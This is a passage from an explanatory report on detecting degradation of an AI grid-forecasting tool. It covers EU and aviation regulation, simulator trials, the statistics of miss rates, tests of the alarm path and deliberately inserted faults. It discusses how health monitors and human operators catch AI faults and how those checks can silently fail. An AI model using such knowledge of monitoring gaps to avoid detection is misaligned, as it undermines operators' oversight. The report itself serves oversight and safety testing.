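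A system on the list can also avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment. Systems already on the market when the duties start get a grace period, which ends if the provider makes a significant change to the design. The amendment's explanation of this rule does not mention retraining. If authorities treated retraining as a design change, a provider would have a reason to delay retraining a model that had drifted.

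### Aviation proposals and nuclear advice

Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to aviation. Instead, the Commission has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares the technical proposals for those rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to individual fields of aviation. EASA (2026) listed the first proposal but not the second when it described its work to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

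In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which is guidance, not law. The draft extends earlier advice on AI assistants to automation that may run with no human user present.

For the September conference, EASA suggested questions that authorities could ask about AI systems, including those for air traffic controllers. The questions cover how users will detect drift and degradation after a system enters service, how alerts and overrides work, and whether the human role is realistic during abnormal operations. EASA gave no numerical standard for a good answer.

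EASA also suggested that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its outputs. If people rely on unverified outputs for safety, the tool should have to qualify. A supplier could therefore save a good deal of work by promising that people will check every output. An authority should ask for evidence that people still do this after months of correct outputs.

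The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It gives developers principles, not legal requirements, and recommends more caution for AI systems that have more autonomy or would do more harm if they failed. The NRC's guidelines on degraded instruments, which shaped the status display described earlier, aren't binding either. According to the NRC, binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders.

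### A simulator trial for the grid tool

Suppose the grid company wants to compare a design that gives operators only alarms about the AI tool with one that adds quality indicators and a status display. Each crew works simulated shifts with one of the designs, and researchers degrade the tool without telling the crew when.

| Condition | What the researchers do | A useful response |
|---|---|---|
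| Sudden fault | Hold the Millbrook thermometer at 12 °C | Stop using the 12 affected forecasts |
| Slow drift | Let new batteries gradually raise the true loading | Allow larger margins and call the engineer |
| Monitor failure | Stop the health monitor but leave the AI tool healthy | Treat its results as "not checked" |
| Shared failure | Corrupt the weather feed that the tool and monitor both use | Switch to the power-flow study |
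| No fault | Change nothing | Keep using the forecasts |

Researchers should alter the data as it enters the system and let the real software process it. If they instead put an alarm on the screen at a chosen moment, they test how operators respond but assume that the monitor would have detected the fault.

Slow drift can take months, so it is hard to fit into a session, and speeding it up would make it easier to notice. The researchers could instead give each crew several sessions that represent different weeks, with larger errors in each later week. Between sessions, the crew would receive only the meter readings that operators in real service would have by then.

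The trial needs four measures, because each can mislead without the others:

- the share of faults that the crew detects
- the time to detection
- false responses, such as rejecting a good forecast
- decisions that rely on bad output.

Suppose crews with alarms only detect 10 of 20 faults, after four minutes on average. Crews with the fuller design detect the same 10 just as quickly and another eight after 11 minutes. Their average detection time is about seven minutes, so the better design looks slower because it also reveals the harder faults. Comparing the share of faults each group detects within 15 minutes avoids this problem.

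A test has to count false responses because a design that made operators distrust every forecast would lead them to "detect" every fault. It also has to count bad decisions separately from detection, because people can stay safe without identifying a fault, as the Sandia crew did, or notice a fault only after acting on a wrong forecast.

Crews can also reach a good result by many routes, which makes their sessions hard to compare. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that NRC researchers deal with this by having a former licensed operator on the research team play the crew's supervisor and keep each session on a similar course. In studies of degradation, though, a supervisor who knows about the fault may give it away or discourage crews from discussing odd readings, which is how the Halden crews detected faults. The grid company should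 therefore also run some sessions with complete, ordinary crews.

The NRC programme used novices in its first large experiments and then tested the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A grid company could likewise use students to eliminate poor designs and save its operators' time for the final comparison.

Watkins and colleagues also show why a questionnaire is not enough. They compared automation that waits for an operator's approval with automation that acts unless the operator stops it, as in the grid tool's proposed ten-minute switch-off. Automation that acts unless stopped sped up some responses but sometimes increased workload, especially on simpler tasks. Trust ratings did not differ significantly overall, and measures such as heart and brain activity showed some effects that participants' ratings missed. The studies concerned automated emergency procedures,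 not a trained model.

### How many trials are enough?

If crews detect all 20 faults in a trial, the result sounds convincing, but the true miss rate could still be well above zero. Let *p* be the true chance of missing a fault. The chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 trials and *p* = 14%, this is about 5%. At 95% confidence, then, a perfect score in 20 trials rules out only miss rates above about 14%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the company needs enough trials to make 0.95ⁿ less than 0.05:

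*n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

It therefore needs 59 trials without a miss. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials, which gives 15% for 20 trials and 5.1% for 59.

A good design can easily fail this test. If crews really miss 1% of faults, they have only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. The company can allow a miss or two if it plans more trials from the start:

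| Misses allowed | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a design with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

It must choose the row before the test starts. Extending a planned 59-trial test to 93 trials after seeing one miss would give a poor design a second chance to pass.

Repeated trials with the same crew are not fully independent either, because an observant crew will tend to do well every time. If each crew does *m* trials and *ρ* measures how similar a crew's results are, from 0 to 1, then *n* trials are worth roughly

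*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten crews, six trials each and *ρ* = 0.2, the 60 trials are worth about 30. A perfect score then shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

The result of the 59 trials also applies only to the mix of faults the company tested. If 50 of the faults were sudden and nine were slow, a perfect score is weak evidence about slow drift. Testing four kinds of fault separately would take 236 trials, which few companies could afford to run with full crews.

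Testing the software and the people separately can reduce the cost. Engineers can test the health monitor without a crew by replaying hundreds of days of recorded data with added faults. If it misses none in 600 independent replays, its miss rate is below about 0.5%. Crews then need to show only that they respond when the monitor signals a fault. If they do so in all 59 trials, the combined miss rate is below about 5.5%, with at least 90% confidence in both results together. The replays must include different faults and conditions, because replaying the same stuck thermometer 600 times would reveal little more than replaying it once.

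Comparing two designs can take even more trials. The company needs about 62 independent trials of each design to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that detects 90% of faults from one that detects 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 95% and 90%, it needs about 435 of each. A small trial can therefore identify a much better design, but it cannot reliably show which of two good designs is better.

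### Why people detect more faults in a test

The alarm threshold in the earlier formula depends on how often operators expect faults. With degradation in one shift in 1,000, the evidence had to be about 20 times as probable in a degraded system as in a healthy one. If half the sessions in a test contain a fault, the threshold drops to 0.02, and almost any oddity is worth investigating. An operator may therefore make a phone call about a slightly odd forecast in the simulator but ignore the same forecast in the control room.

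Visual search experiments have measured a similar effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people had become less willing to report a target, not less able to see it. They also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners. The task differs from monitoring a grid, but the results suggest that a miss rate measured with frequent faults could be several times too low.

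Making faults rare in the simulator would help, but if only one session in 20 contained a fault, the company would need 1,180 sessions to get 59 faults. A method that needs fewer sessions is to hide the AI fault in ordinary training on storms and line failures, and to tell operators only that researchers are studying how the crew works. The first fault each crew meets is then the most informative, because afterwards the crew will expect another. The company should report those first results separately and treat the overall detection rate as an upper limit for normal service.

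### Testing the alarm path in service

Even a well-designed alarm can stop working after it enters service. The alarm path includes the health monitor, the alarm software, the network, the operator's console and its loudspeaker. A failure anywhere along this path can go unnoticed until an alarm is needed.

Regular tests limit how long such a failure lasts. If the path fails silently at an average rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of *T*, the share of time it is out of action is approximately

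λ*T*/2

by the same arithmetic as for an operator's own checks. Suppose the path fails once in two years. With monthly tests it is out of action about 2% of the time, and with weekly tests about 0.5%. With one test a year, the share is about 21%. (The approximation gives 25%, since it is less accurate for long intervals.) A monitor that detects 95% of degradations would then warn operators of only about 75%.

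The test should start with an altered input and end when an operator confirms that she heard the alarm. Separate tests of the monitor and the loudspeaker could both succeed even if the connection between them had failed. Testing at a busy hour is also worthwhile, because at Zurich in 2002 the computer issued an audible warning that nobody in the room heard. The company should also test messages to engineers, including whether technical staff then tell the control room, which is the step that failed at FirstEnergy.

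A test can cause a failure if someone disconnects part of the system and forgets to reconnect it, as the MISO analyst forgot to restore his program's trigger in 2003. If this happens in one test out of 200 and lasts until the next test, the path is out of action 0.5% of the time from this cause alone. Testing more often would not reduce that share, but software that automatically restores the normal settings could.

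### Faults inserted during normal work

The company can test whether an alarm reaches operators even if they know about the test in advance. To find out whether they notice unexpected degradation, it could insert a known fault during normal work.

Airport security does this with threat image projection. Software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was artificial. Supervisors can measure how many of these images each screener detects, and the screener gets feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

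The luggage experiments also support practice with feedback. People who had short periods with many targets and immediate feedback remained more willing to report targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. This laboratory result favours short bursts of practice over occasional inserted images. A grid company could get a similar benefit from a simulator session just before summer, without putting false forecasts on a live screen.

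Inserting false data during live operation is riskier on a grid than at an airport. A screener can examine a bag again, but an operator who redirects power because of a false forecast has already changed the grid. The company should run these tests only on lines loaded far below their limits, keep false values away from automatic controls, and have the software reveal the test before anyone can act on it. It should also suspend the tests during storms and staff shortages.

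Inserting one fault a week would add little error, since the tool makes 33,600 hourly forecasts a week for its 200 lines. But the company would need 59 weeks without a miss to show a miss rate below 5%. By then, each of the five crews would have had only about 12 tests, far too few to judge them individually.

Inserted faults can also change how operators interpret real ones. If a control room has one real fault and 52 tests a year, 98% of the faults operators find are tests. Operators might then respond less urgently or learn to recognise tests by some detail. They should follow the same procedure for every fault until the software identifies it as a test.

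### Reviewing missed degradations

The simulator and inserted faults cover only the problems that someone thought of, so the company should also investigate each time an engineer finds that the AI function degraded without the operators noticing. It should work out when the degradation began, when the first evidence was available, who saw that evidence and how many decisions relied on bad output. It should review harmless cases too, because the same fault might do damage on a busier day.

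EU law won't provide most of these cases, because the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report only serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) concerns that duty. A stuck thermometer that caused a few wrong forecasts on a quiet night would not count as a serious incident. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for drift that develops over six months or more, so the grid company should keep at least two summers' data.

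The company can estimate how many degradations nobody noticed by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose engineers' checks find 20 degradations in a year, operators report ten, and five appear on both lists. The engineers found half of the operators' cases, so they may have found about half of all cases:

20 × 10 / 5 = 40

Together the two groups found 25 faults, which leaves about 15 that neither noticed. The real number is probably higher, because both groups are more likely to find obvious faults than subtle ones.
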